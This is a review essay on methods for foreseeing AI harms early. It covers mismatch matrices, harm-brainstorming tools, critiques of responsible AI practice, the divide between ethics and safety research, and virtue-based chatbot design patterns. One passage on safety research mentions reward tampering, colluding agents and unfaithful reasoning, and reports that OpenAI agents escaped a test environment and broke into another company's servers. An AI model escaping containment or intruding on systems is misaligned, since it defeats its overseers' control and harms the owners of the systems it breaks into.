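An AI mismatch is a gap between how well a model must perform for a task to be useful and safe and how well it can realistically perform. To find out where such gaps come from, Saxena and colleagues collected AI failures from two public incident databases and from published lists of harms. Leaving out deliberate misuse gave them 478 cases, which they reduced to 261 by merging those with similar causes and outcomes. They then added 64 widely used applications, such as Siri and medical imaging software, and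 449 industry case studies gathered by the software company Evidently AI, for a total of 774. About two-thirds of the collection came from outside the records of harm, so the team could also study products that seemed to work, although industry case studies probably make products look better than they are.

The researchers rated each case on how much expertise its task demands and how well an AI must perform to be worth using. They wrote possible causes of trouble on sticky notes and sorted them into seven factors in weekly meetings over twelve months. They then turned each factor into a three-by-three matrix with the riskiest squares in red. "Performance" means how well the system does a job that somebody needs done, which a test score may not capture. For example, a model could predict a child's future accurately and still be of no use to a social worker who must decide whether the child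 is safe tonight.

| Matrix | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Riskiest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Expected performance | Minimum performance the task needs | Low expected, high needed |
| Disparate performance | Expected gap between groups | Importance of avoiding a gap | Large gap that matters a lot |
| Cost of errors | Expected performance | Severity of an error's consequences | Frequent and severe errors |
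| Data quality | Actual quality of the data | Task's tolerance for poor data | Poor data, low tolerance |
| Model unobservables | Importance of factors missing from the data | Effect of their absence on performance | Important factors, large effect |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors | Tolerance for errors | Frequent errors, low tolerance |
| Error detection and mitigation | Ease of detecting errors | Effort needed to deal with them | Hard to detect, costly to fix |

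A team bases its decision on the matrices for required performance, disparate performance and cost of errors. It uses the matrices for data quality and model unobservables to help estimate how well the model will perform, and the two remaining matrices to help judge how much an error would matter.

Speech recognition shows how one technology can fall into different squares. Saxena and colleagues contrast transcribing a voicemail with transcribing a court case. If the software gets one word in twenty wrong, a 60-word voicemail will contain about three errors, but the reader can still tell that the dentist wants to move an appointment, and can play the message if unsure. A 10,000-word hearing will contain about 500 errors, and one of them might turn "I did" into "I didn't". Expected performance is moderate in both cases, but the minimum needed is moderate for the voicemail and excellent for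 the court, so only the court transcript has a mismatch. The court transcript would also do badly on disparate performance if the software misheard Black speakers nearly twice as often as white speakers, as some systems have. A court could narrow the gap by having a stenographer correct the transcript against the recording.

For an LLM, the paper's clearest example is a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft legal motions. This use falls in a high-risk area of the error detection and mitigation matrix. Errors are hard to detect because an invented citation looks like a real one, and dealing with them means checking every citation and argument, which takes up the time the lawyer hoped to save. Where a use falls on the matrix depends on the product as well as the idea. If the software looked up each citation in a database of cases and marked any it couldn't find, invented cases would be easy to spot.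 The lawyer would still have to check whether the genuine cases support the argument.

### Six products in three pairs

Saxena and colleagues tried the matrices on six real products, in pairs from the same field. The most instructive pair comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which built two systems that use the county's administrative records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. When someone reports suspected maltreatment, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the family a risk score, and a high enough score triggers an investigation unless a supervisor formally overrides it. Hello Baby uses its prediction to offer extra help to families with newborns. Parents can refuse, and basic services are open to everyone.

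The records are patchy and over-represent poor and minority families, so the researchers expect moderate performance from both systems. The screening tool needs excellent performance because a false alarm can contribute to separating a family, and a missed case can end in a child's death. A false alarm from Hello Baby leads to an unnecessary offer of help. The two systems use much the same data to make much the same prediction, and the difference in risk comes almost entirely from how the county uses that prediction.

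The other pairs follow a similar pattern. The owner of the technology site Gizmodo had an LLM write and publish entertainment articles without an editor, and many contained factual errors. Duolingo, a language-learning company, has an LLM suggest material to its teaching experts, who may keep three sentences out of ten. Thomson Reuters sells banks and retailers a product called CLEAR, which can hold a suspicious payment until a person reviews it. The company's Fraud Detect product uses less reliable data to look for fraud in applications for public benefits, and it can deny or suspend a claim automatically. Saxena and colleagues report that about 600,000 vulnerable Californians went without benefits as a result.

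The advice to choose uses where people can catch mistakes, or where mistakes do little harm, is sensible. But the cases are weak evidence that the matrices can predict harm, because the researchers already knew how the products had turned out. Two teams might also place the same product differently in the matrices. The paper itself describes the errors of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment, as both severe and common, then soon afterwards calls them rare.

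Estimates of what a model can do also go out of date. The Gizmodo bot got the order of the Star Wars films wrong, and Saxena and colleagues thought that getting it right required an understanding of time that LLMs could not achieve. Current models easily order the films correctly. A team that rejects an idea because no model is good enough should write down how good the model would have to be, so that it can reconsider the idea later.

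The matrices also leave out harms that don't come from poor performance. Adopting AI led Duolingo to lay off 10% of its contractors, and critics have accused CLEAR of unethical data collection. The paper reports both, yet treats each product as the better one in its pair because it works well enough for its task.

### What happened when practitioners tried early methods

Jung and colleagues wanted to know whether working professionals could sort good AI ideas from bad ones. They recruited 15 people, including designers, data scientists and product managers, without telling them that the study concerned ethics. The participants worked in four teams, pretending to be employees of an education company, and considered six AI concepts. Each person rated a concept high, medium or low on 15 questions about whether people would want it and whether the company could build and afford it. Four of the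 questions were directly about harm, bias or misuse. Each team then placed the concepts on a chart of risk against benefit.

All four teams rated the same two ideas as high risk and low benefit. One was to evaluate teachers using classroom video, test scores and student ratings, and the other was to monitor students' faces and eyes during exams for signs of cheating. Most teams favoured an AI career adviser and an LLM-based programming tutor. The agreement is encouraging, but the worst ideas may have been easy to recognise, because the researchers deliberately chose ideas that ranged from safe to risky and drew on recorded incidents for the risky ones. Teams agreed quickly about risk but argued longer about benefit, because participants kept asking who would benefit.

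In interviews afterwards, however, most participants said they had no influence over which new products their employers built. Those who did said that board members or investors often overruled them in favour of ambitious, fashionable ideas. A method that helps a team recognise a bad idea will achieve little if the team doesn't decide what gets built.

Developers often write plans that their colleagues can't follow well enough to criticise. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool meant to address this. The developer lays out a plan in blocks, one for each stage of the work, and a product manager and a designer then look for choices that could cause harm. Eighteen practitioners tested the tool in six teams of three, on scenarios adapted from real incidents. The table gives the average number of harmful choices each reviewer found.

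| What the reviewer used | Harmful choices found |
|---|---|
| Google Docs with Microsoft's guide to modelling harms | 1.9 |
| AI LEGO with a checklist for each stage | 3.7 |
| AI LEGO with the checklist and LLM-simulated members of the public | 5.6 |

Two of the researchers, who did not know which tool had been used to find each harm, judged the harms found with AI LEGO more likely to occur but no more severe.

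*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that works earlier still, while someone is writing the prompt for a new LLM product. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and warns the writer if enough of them are similar. An LLM then suggests how people might use the product, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. In the test, 42 people at Google listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. Each practised on a different product with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide, and then listed harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, the second list had 2.42 more harms than the first after Farsight, 3.00 more after the simpler version and 0.14 fewer after the guide. The harms on the second list were no more likely or severe than those on the first.

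A longer list of harms is a doubtful measure of success. The seven raters who scored the harms in the *Farsight* study barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 on likelihood and 0.09 on severity. For example, three of them rated the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Farsight gave no advice on preventing harms, and some participants came away anxious about problems they could not solve.

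Software can also list more possible harms than anyone has time to consider. In *AHA! Facilitating AI Impact Assessment by Generating Examples of Harms*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues collected 4,113 examples for five scenarios. The responsible AI professionals they interviewed found harms they thought they would have missed, but said that reviewing the list might become the hard part. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports that AI help sometimes improved teams' ideas about harms and remedies, but that the teams wanted to make the judgments themselves.

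None of the four main studies followed a product to release. Saxena and colleagues looked back at products already in use, and the other three studies stopped once participants had sorted the ideas or listed the harms. The *Farsight* study tested people once, right after they used the tool, and Wu and colleagues leave trials inside real companies to future work. It is therefore unknown whether a team that finds three more harms builds a safer product or abandons more bad ideas.

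Newer work has a similar limit. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values and Harms* (2026) bases its favourable verdict on a survey of 30 designers and interviews with 12. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of RAI work in companies, which relied on methods such as interviews, surveys, workshops and observation. These methods are good for finding out how staff work, but researchers need measurements from products in use, such as trials of changes to deployed chatbots, to learn whether users come to less harm.

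### Misuse, and models with no single task

Saxena and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography and identity theft, because they focus on systems that fail when used as intended. Their central comparison can mislead when applied to misuse. Software that copies a person's voice perfectly has no gap between required and expected performance, yet it is more useful to a fraudster than software that does it badly. Other early methods at least include misuse. Jung and colleagues' rating sheet includes a question about how easily bad actors could exploit a system, and Farsight suggests possible misuses alongside intended uses.

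A general-purpose LLM is harder to assess with a matrix, because every matrix starts from a task. The housing charity planning an eviction chatbot has a task, so it can ask how accurate advice about a court deadline must be and whether a tenant would notice a mistake. It may well settle for the tool that only finds the right form. The company that trained the underlying model cannot work this way, because people use the same model to write poems, fix code and ask about chest pain, so it has no single level of performance to reach.

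Farsight's suggestions are meant to help developers consider many possible uses one by one. But participants found the range of uses too wide to imagine. "You don't really know how your tool could be used", a software engineer told the *Farsight* researchers. The software's guesses were also uneven. For a maths tutor, it suggested that scammers might use the product to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this relevant, and others thought it absurd.

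Rejecting an idea for a tool also has less effect when people can use a general-purpose chatbot for the same task. When the teams in Jung and colleagues' study discussed the programming tutor, some participants asked what it would add, since students already take their assignments to ChatGPT. Similarly, a law firm may decide not to build a tool for drafting motions and then find that its lawyers use a chatbot anyway. Judging an idea before it is built therefore suits organisations that put a model to a particular use better than it suits the companies that make the model. Those companies can still decide how the model should behave across many uses, which is the aim of design patterns for chatbots.

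### Hard to foresee early, hard to change late

Early judgment also faces an older problem, called the control dilemma or the Collingridge dilemma, after the technology scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can be sure what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, people and organisations depend on it, and changing it is difficult.

The Computing Community Consortium's *Addressing Harms* (2024), a statement from a group that promotes computing research, uses self-driving cars to show why harms are hard to foresee. Each car may use less energy per mile than one with a human driver, but total emissions could still rise if the convenience leads people to travel many more miles. An engineer who studied only the car would miss the increase. *ECHO* (2025), which proposes a method for tracing harms to the biases behind them, notes that as development advances,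 organisations commit resources and have less room for fundamental changes.

How much the dilemma matters depends partly on how new the idea is. Gizmodo's owner could have foreseen its trouble, because CNET and Men's Journal had already been forced to rewrite AI-generated articles full of errors. Researchers are trying to make such precedents easier to find. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that ranks past incidents by how well they match the features of a planned product. These methods will be weakest where nothing similar has happened. Farsight's warning symbol stays neutral if a prompt resembles no recorded incident, regardless of the real danger.

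Some harms go unforeseen because nobody looked for them. The Computing Community Consortium calls these "willfully unforeseen" and blames incentives, since companies tend to reward employees for the benefits of what they build, not for considering its wider effects. In early interviews for *Farsight*, none of the six participants without responsible AI expertise had considered harms while writing prompts. Even an hour with a rating sheet would help with this kind of ignorance, and it takes very little effort compared with building the wrong product.

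Some late changes are also harder than others. A company can rewrite a chatbot's system instructions in an afternoon, but it will struggle to withdraw a product that customers pay for or replace a model's training data. Early review is therefore most useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as what to predict, which data to use and whether the system will act without a person's approval.

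Allegheny County turned to Hello Baby only after its screening tool had, according to Saxena and colleagues, harmed families and disrupted social workers' practice. They believe the county could have seen the mismatch before it built the tool. They may be right, since the gaps in its records could have been found earlier, but the county may have needed the experience to learn how much those gaps mattered. They advise starting with a use that tolerates moderate performance and improving the system once it proves useful, which allows for both possibilities. If Hello Baby's predictions had been poor, some families would have received unnecessary offers of help, and the county would have learned about its data without investigating anyone.

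## The charge that it covers too little

Early review can catch only the kinds of harm reviewers look for, and critics say that RAI reviewers look for too few. Some argue that the field offers technical fixes for organisational problems. Others argue that it tests models in isolation and neglects what happens when people use them. Still others say that researchers have split into an ethics camp and a safety camp, each overlooking the risks that worry the other.

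### Technical fixes for organisational problems

Organisations that adopt RAI principles often fail to act on them. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) reviewed research on why this happens and grouped the reasons into four barriers. One is perceived neutrality, the belief that people who make a tool bear no responsibility for its use. On this view, someone who makes a pipe is not to blame if a customer turns it into a gun, and a software developer does not need to ask who the customers are.

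Another barrier is lack of power to act. Ruster cites a study in which software engineers recognised a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist, but many did nothing because they feared losing income, future jobs or a work visa. Like most of the practitioners in Jung and colleagues' study, they needed authority more than a better tool for finding harms.

Modular supply chains are a barrier because they divide responsibility among the different teams and companies that make the parts of an AI product, few of which understand the whole. Developers in one study readily acknowledged harms but thought dealing with them was somebody else's job. The remaining barrier is organisational culture. Developers at start-ups, for instance, set ethical concerns aside because they were only building a prototype, though early versions influence the finished product.

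Ruster uses Nabavi and Browne's framework of four zones of intervention to find out where an organisation could tackle these barriers. The last column of the table applies the framework to the housing charity's eviction chatbot.

| Zone | What changes there | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Settings of a model or algorithm | The chatbot expresses more doubt about court deadlines |
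| Process | Technical and social procedures, and feedback | Staff read a sample of conversations every week |
| Pathway | Rules, incentives and flows of information | A named adviser gains the authority to switch the chatbot off |
| Purpose | Intentions and basic assumptions | The charity decides whether it wants to cut staff costs or keep more tenants housed |

In Ruster's analysis, the barriers lie in all four zones, but technical methods work mainly in the parameter and process zones. For example, a fairness toolkit can reveal a bias, but it cannot protect an engineer who delays a launch because of that bias. Changes of purpose could achieve the most but are the hardest to make. One proposal in the purpose zone is that AI governance should aim to promote human flourishing as well as reduce harm.

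Ruster calls a method "technical" if it treats RAI as a problem with known solutions that an organisation can carry out through its existing structures. Checklists, audits and impact assessments therefore count as technical, even though people fill them in. This definition produces part of the result, because a method that changed an organisation's structures would not count as technical. An impact assessment could be classified either way. It adds a process if staff file it and launch anyway, but it changes the rules, which belong to the pathway zone, if a bad result can stop the launch.

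Still, experience from before the AI boom gives the worry some support. Ruster cites a study of large American companies in the 1990s. Many had ethics codes, which cost little, but they varied widely in how far they put the codes into practice.

Ruster also collects six kinds of alternative from the literature. Under "ethics as a service", an independent board supplies an ethical code, a design process and regular audits, and developers adapt them to each product. In "located accountability", developers pass on what they know about a component's flaws, and customers write such disclosures into contracts. The housing charity could use this to demand test results from the company that rents it the model. Indigenous approaches give communities authority over data about them. The other three change how designers work, treat everyone involved in making an AI system as part of one network, or change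 an organisation's culture, for example by rewarding employees who take risks for the public good.

None of the six targets the parameter zone, where a developer would reduce a model's error rate, so they cannot replace technical methods. Ruster recommends using both. The effects of the six are also uncertain. Ruster quotes a 2021 paper that found little evidence that RAI tools make algorithmic systems easier to govern, but gives no measurements of how well the alternatives work.

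Records of actual harm are better evidence that technical methods miss a lot. Hadan (2025), in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, found widespread harm from poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. Many of its cases involve single-purpose systems, which would be missed by rules that identify dangerous models by computing power. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) recommends prioritising public disclosure, education and careful regulation. Companies are unlikely to fill this gap through their own research, which covers a narrower range of topics than university research.

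### Tests that leave out the user

*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025), a proposal for doctoral research, reports that human-AI interaction accounts for 69% of real-world AI harms but accounted for less than 10% of safety evaluations in 2024. Because the two figures come from different studies, which counted different things, the contrast suggests but does not establish that researchers mostly test for the wrong things.

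The 69% comes from *Decoding Real-World AI Incidents*, a 2024 article by De Miguel Velazquez and three colleagues. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that anyone can submit and editors review. Most of its sources are news reports, so the figure describes harms that somebody noticed and reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that sudden harms leading to lawsuits or headlines are more likely to be recorded than slow or private ones. A teenager's gradual dependence on a chatbot will seldom make the news, so the database probably contains too few harms of that kind.

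The percentage also depends on how researchers sort the incidents. The AI Incident Database has counts under another scheme, developed at MIT, in which human-computer interaction is one of seven kinds of risk. The database's summary lists five of the seven, from malicious use with 283 incidents down to privacy and security with 76, and leaves out human-computer interaction. If these are the five largest, as the descending order suggests, interaction accounts for less than 8% of the incidents. The two results need not conflict, because a lawyer's filing with invented citations might count as misinformation if the scheme sorts by type of risk, and as an interaction harm if it sorts by where the trouble arose.

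De Miguel Velazquez cites *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) for the figure of less than 10%. The paper, by a team at Google DeepMind, divides evaluations into three layers. If the risk is false information, a capability test measures how often a model produces it. A human-interaction test measures whether people believe it, which may depend on who they are and whether the product labels generated text. A systemic-impact test checks for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the media.

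Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the evaluations they knew of and assigned each to a layer. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a way of scoring the results, or a method such as an experiment with users, as long as someone had applied it to a generative AI system. They counted each published evaluation once, however many companies or laboratories ran it. They stopped collecting on 10 October 2023, so the figure does not cover 2024.

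The gap was real at the time, whatever the exact percentage. Weidinger and colleagues call human-interaction evaluations "rare". Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, based on more than 200 evaluations in English published up to 15 December 2023. Coverage was limited even for familiar harms. Of the 83 evaluations of representational harm that Weidinger and colleagues found, 17% dealt with bias about men, women and occupations, while traits such as age, religion and disability received little attention.

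The incident records, however, go back to 2013 and cover AI of every kind, whereas the evaluations concern only generative AI, so the sevenfold difference between the percentages does not show that researchers neglect interaction to that degree. The shares also need not match, because writing a new set of test questions takes far less effort than following several hundred users for a month, and one such study may be worth more than dozens of question sets.

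A stronger reason to test interaction is that other tests cannot detect some harms. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that most tests judge a single answer to a single prompt. Suppose a lonely user talks to a chatbot every evening, and the chatbot always replies warmly and invites another question. Each reply would pass a safety test, but the repetition may still lead the user to withdraw from friends. Other behaviour appears only after several turns. For example, chatbots more often claim to have feelings or a relationship with the user as a conversation goes on.

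Standard tests also assume a typical user, although models adapt their answers to the person they seem to be addressing. A test of the text alone cannot establish its effect, because a grader may recognise that an answer is manipulative without knowing whether it changed anyone's mind. De Miguel Velazquez cites a study in which LLMs that did very well on medical tests gave less accurate results when members of the public used them.

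Ibrahim and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, think the field can close this gap by running experiments with people, analysing real conversations or simulating users with software. Experiments are expensive and somewhat artificial, and companies rarely share their conversation logs. Simulated users, like the "John" in Microsoft's system for measuring harms, allow longer conversations but cannot become dependent on a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining the methods. Once an experiment has linked a particular behaviour to an effect on people, developers can test for that behaviour cheaply.

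Most existing multi-turn tests assume that the user is malicious. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses LLMs to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, lends this assumption some support, showing that the share of incidents caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021. But ordinary use needs attention too. According to TIME, reports of human-computer interaction incidents rose in 2025, including cases of so-called ChatGPT psychosis, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell. The accuracy of these trends depends on how well LLMs sort the reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) examined this by comparing eight LLMs with expert reviewers.

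De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to connect recorded harm with design. They used an LLM to pick out 286 workplace incidents from the 1,256 in the database. They asked 202 workers what an AI system should be like for tasks they knew well, using twelve pairs of opposite traits such as imaginative and practical, and asked 197 developers the same questions. They then used the LLM to judge whether the system in each incident had a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had the opposite trait.

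By this measure, unwanted traits caused 83% of the workplace incidents that matched the surveyed tasks. Developers' preferences could account for 74% of the affected tasks. Both percentages are probably too high. A common complaint was that workers wanted a precise system and got a basic one, and almost any error fits that description. With twelve pairs of traits to consider, the LLM also had many chances to find something wrong. The survey covered developers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the people who built the systems that failed.

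### An ethics camp and a safety camp

Researchers in AI ethics start from injustice and harms that people already suffer. They study racial bias, face recognition, software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. They often propose giving the people affected a part in the design. Some argue that warnings about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and that talk of future catastrophe obscures present harm.

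AI safety researchers start from what capable systems might do and try to prevent harm before it occurs. They study agents that tamper with their own reward signals, systems that improve themselves, groups of agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Their remedies include monitoring that reasoning and examining a model's internal workings. The best argument for starting early is that nobody can repair a catastrophe afterwards. The ethics camp's argument that systems lack dangerous abilities has also weakened, now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's servers.

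*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measures how much the camps discuss each other's work. It uses 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. Safety researchers have no equivalent conference, so the safety collection combines peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Both collections run to July 2025.

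An LLM, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score reflects how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper gets a 2 for a passing citation and a 4 if the other field's positions are its central topic. The integration score reflects how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, then defined four modes of engagement by whether each score was high or low.

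| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

These counts leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online. A confronting paper rejects the other field's view of the problem, while a coexisting paper connects the two sets of concerns without examining the other field's arguments. A bridging paper does both, for instance by taking a safety technique for training models on human preferences and asking whose preferences the models should learn. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confronting papers, and safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers.

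Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scores don't measure motive. A paper on speech recognition errors has no particular reason to mention self-improving AI, so it would fall into this group whatever its authors thought of safety research. The group also includes many papers that mention the other field briefly. Without a similar count for other neighbouring fields, it is hard to say whether 95.4% is unusual.

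The smaller counts depend heavily on the LLM's judgment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves checked the 172 papers that the LLM had first placed outside the disengaged group and 100 that it had placed inside. Agreement, corrected for chance, was initially 0.48 out of 1 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where scores differed, they read the LLM's reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures do not come from independent judgments.

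A sample of 100 could also miss many errors. If the LLM had misclassified 2% of the papers it labelled disengaged, the sample would contain about two of them and the whole group about 67, which is more than all the bridging papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", where one would expect to find bridging, and online forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers hold much of their debate.

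Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to work together more, but they also give reasons for keeping them apart. Independent groups can pursue different assumptions, and a forced synthesis might weaken both. The fields have different priorities and funding sources, and some of their goals may directly conflict. Researchers who stay out of the dispute can do their work without first settling moral questions. Confrontation can also usefully expose whose evidence is treated as authoritative and how money affects the debate.

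These are good reasons not to merge the fields. Two groups with different worries will probably cover more risks than one group that has to agree on its priorities, and someone who studies reward tampering does not need expertise in face recognition. Separation does more harm when a problem needs both kinds of knowledge. Only six of the papers outside the disengaged group consider whether AI systems that are safe individually might be dangerous together, through collusion or shared weaknesses.

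Safeguards can also work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups, and a proof that it is harder to make a model both robust and private than to achieve either alone. Yet none of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers do. A developer who tightens a toxicity filter needs to know how much abuse still gets through and whose harmless speech it now blocks.

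## Designing chatbots from an ethical tradition

Ethics and safety researchers disagree about which harms matter most, but both usually start from harms. Some designers would rather start from an account of what makes a human life go well, then work out what kind of chatbot belongs in such a life. They think a product could avoid every harm on a list and still leave its users worse off.

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, is an example of starting from a list. It draws on hundreds of existing taxonomies of dark patterns, which are deceptive or manipulative design choices, to identify 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. A chatbot with none of these patterns would trick nobody. But a user who asked it how to handle every quarrel with a friend might be worse at handling quarrels alone after a year, even if each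 answer was honest and sensible. Megan Levis Scheirer, an engineer at the University of Notre Dame, discusses this worry, known as "moral deskilling", in the Institute for Social Concerns' *Catholic social teaching in a digital age* (2026).

### Preferences and virtues

Value sensitive design, in which designers ask the people affected by a product what they care about, already goes beyond harms. Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that designers learn from such interviews what people want, but not which wishes deserve weight. If users of a companion chatbot want it to say that it loves them, the designer still needs a reason to grant or refuse that wish. Manders-Huits and later critics concluded that designers using the method need an explicit ethical theory.

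In *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) accept this criticism and take their theory from virtue ethics. Virtue ethicists ask what a good life consists of and which character traits, such as honesty or temperance, people need to live one, whereas consequentialists judge an act by its results and deontologists by whether it follows moral rules. Aristotle, Confucius, the Buddha, and thinkers in the Hindu, Jewish, Christian and Muslim traditions gave overlapping but different answers to the virtue ethicists' questions. The philosopher Shannon Vallor popularised applying virtue ethics to new technology in her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*. Designers who follow this approach ask which habits a product encourages in its users and which qualities it needs to encourage good habits.

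Most earlier work only named virtues that a search engine or a social network should support. An engineer can do little with the advice that a product should promote temperance. Conwill and colleagues wanted recommendations specific enough to build, so they wrote design patterns. A design pattern is a reusable description of a common design problem, its context and a solution. The architect Christopher Alexander introduced the idea in the 1960s, and software engineers took it up in the 1990s.

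### How Virtue-Guided Technology Design works

The method has three steps, which Conwill and colleagues adapted from value sensitive design. They illustrate it with a designer who wants a video service to embody temperance.

In the conceptual step, the designer works out what the virtue means for this kind of product. A temperate video service would not encourage people to watch for hours. In the technical step, the designer lists the features of existing services and marks each one as upholding or violating the virtue. Netflix's autoplay violates temperance because the next episode starts without anyone choosing it. If several services have the same fault, the designer writes a pattern that corrects it, in this case by playing only what the user selects. The designer records the pattern's name, intent, solution and trade-offs, along with the virtues it should embody. In the empirical step,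 the designer interviews people to find out whether the pattern embodies those virtues and would improve the product.

Conwill and colleagues first tried the method on social media, using Catholic Social Teaching. The Catholic Church developed this doctrine in response to the injustices of the Industrial Revolution and addresses it to anyone concerned with social justice. Three of the researchers had identified eight main principles in an earlier book. The team dropped two, on workers' rights and on rights and responsibilities, because for social media these had more to do with how a company is run than with what it builds. The table gives the remaining six.

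| Principle | Central idea | What it implied for social media |
|---|---|---|
| Life and dignity of the human person | People matter more than things | Take only the attention that a meaningful exchange needs |
| Call to family, community and participation | Everyone has a right and a duty to take part in society | Do not try to replace meeting in person |
| Option for the poor and vulnerable | The needs of the weakest come first | Put users' well-being ahead of excess profit |
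| Solidarity | Concern extends to people everywhere | Help people act on global problems without overwhelming them |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them | Let groups moderate themselves |
| Care of God's creation | People should protect one another and the planet | Leave users free to attend to the world around them |

The team then examined X, TikTok, BeReal, Gmail and Discord. An exchange of emails is private and comes to an end, while a feed on X or TikTok is public and never does. From this contrast they wrote a pattern called Chats Over Feeds. They drafted eleven patterns, kept seven, and interviewed 24 technology researchers and professionals about them. Each participant said whether a pattern would be good for social media overall, bad for it, or too mixed to call. The team turned the answers into a score:

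score = (positive answers − negative answers) ÷ number of participants

A score of 1 means everyone approved, and −1 means everyone disapproved. The scores below are calculated from the published counts.

| Pattern | What changes | Positive / mixed / negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification Intentionality | The app sends only essential notifications | 24 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 |
| Clear Algorithmic Comprehension | Users learn why they see a post and can change what the app recommends | 21 / 3 / 0 | 0.88 |
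| Moderated Mingling | Large groups set their own rules of conduct | 18 / 5 / 1 | 0.71 |
| Chats Over Feeds | Messages take priority over feeds | 12 / 11 / 1 | 0.46 |
| Moderated Entry | Large groups check that new members are real people | 14 / 6 / 4 | 0.42 |
| Friends Over Followers | Open-ended sharing happens among people who have added each other | 12 / 9 / 3 | 0.38 |
| No Lurking | Users see other people's posts only after posting something themselves | 6 / 5 / 13 | −0.29 |

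No Lurking, which asks people to post before they read, is the most interesting result because it follows directly from the principle that people have a duty to participate. Nineteen of the 24 participants worried that people would learn less, and four worried that users would have to share things before they were ready. A designer working from the principle alone could have built this feature, even though most participants thought it would do more harm than good.

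Conwill and colleagues adopted an ethical theory because people's preferences are an unreliable guide to what is good, yet they tested the resulting designs partly by asking people whether they approved of them. Thoughtful technologists can spot drawbacks that the designer missed, but their approval doesn't show that fewer notifications would make anyone more temperate. Showing that would require building the feature and studying the people who use it.

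### Five patterns for chatbots

In *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?*, Lad, Conwill and Levis Scheirer (2026) applied the method to LLMs, partly in response to the complaint that RAI intervenes too late. They kept the same six principles, consulted Vatican sources for definitions and considered what each principle would mean in different uses of an LLM. They then looked for features of existing LLMs that upheld or violated the principles. They drafted seven patterns, chose the five with the most potential for discussion and presented them to 13 people with technical backgrounds.

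| Pattern | What changes | Positive / mixed / negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights Reinforcement | Ethical guardrails steer the model away from harmful answers | 12 / 1 / 0 | 0.92 |
| Anti-Anthropomorphic AI | The chatbot acts less like a person and makes clear that a machine wrote the answer | 9 / 4 / 0 | 0.69 |
| Power in the Parameters | Users can adjust technical settings of the model | 10 / 2 / 1 | 0.69 |
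| Cross-Lingual Consistency | The model's answers in other languages match its English answers more closely | 9 / 3 / 1 | 0.62 |
| Careful Context | The model works with less text at a time | 7 / 5 / 1 | 0.46 |

The score is the number of positive answers minus the number of negative ones, divided by the 13 participants. Rights Reinforcement scores 0.92, with 12 positive answers and no negative ones, and Careful Context scores 0.46, with 7 positive and 1 negative. Mixed answers count as zero, so Anti-Anthropomorphic AI and Power in the Parameters have the same score even though only Power in the Parameters received any negative answers.

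Rights Reinforcement would change the content of a chatbot's answers. The chatbot might challenge a user's dark line of thought instead of going along with it. Participants discussing safety wanted chatbots to stop reinforcing ideas that could lead to suicide, and several mentioned the danger of using a chatbot in place of a therapist.

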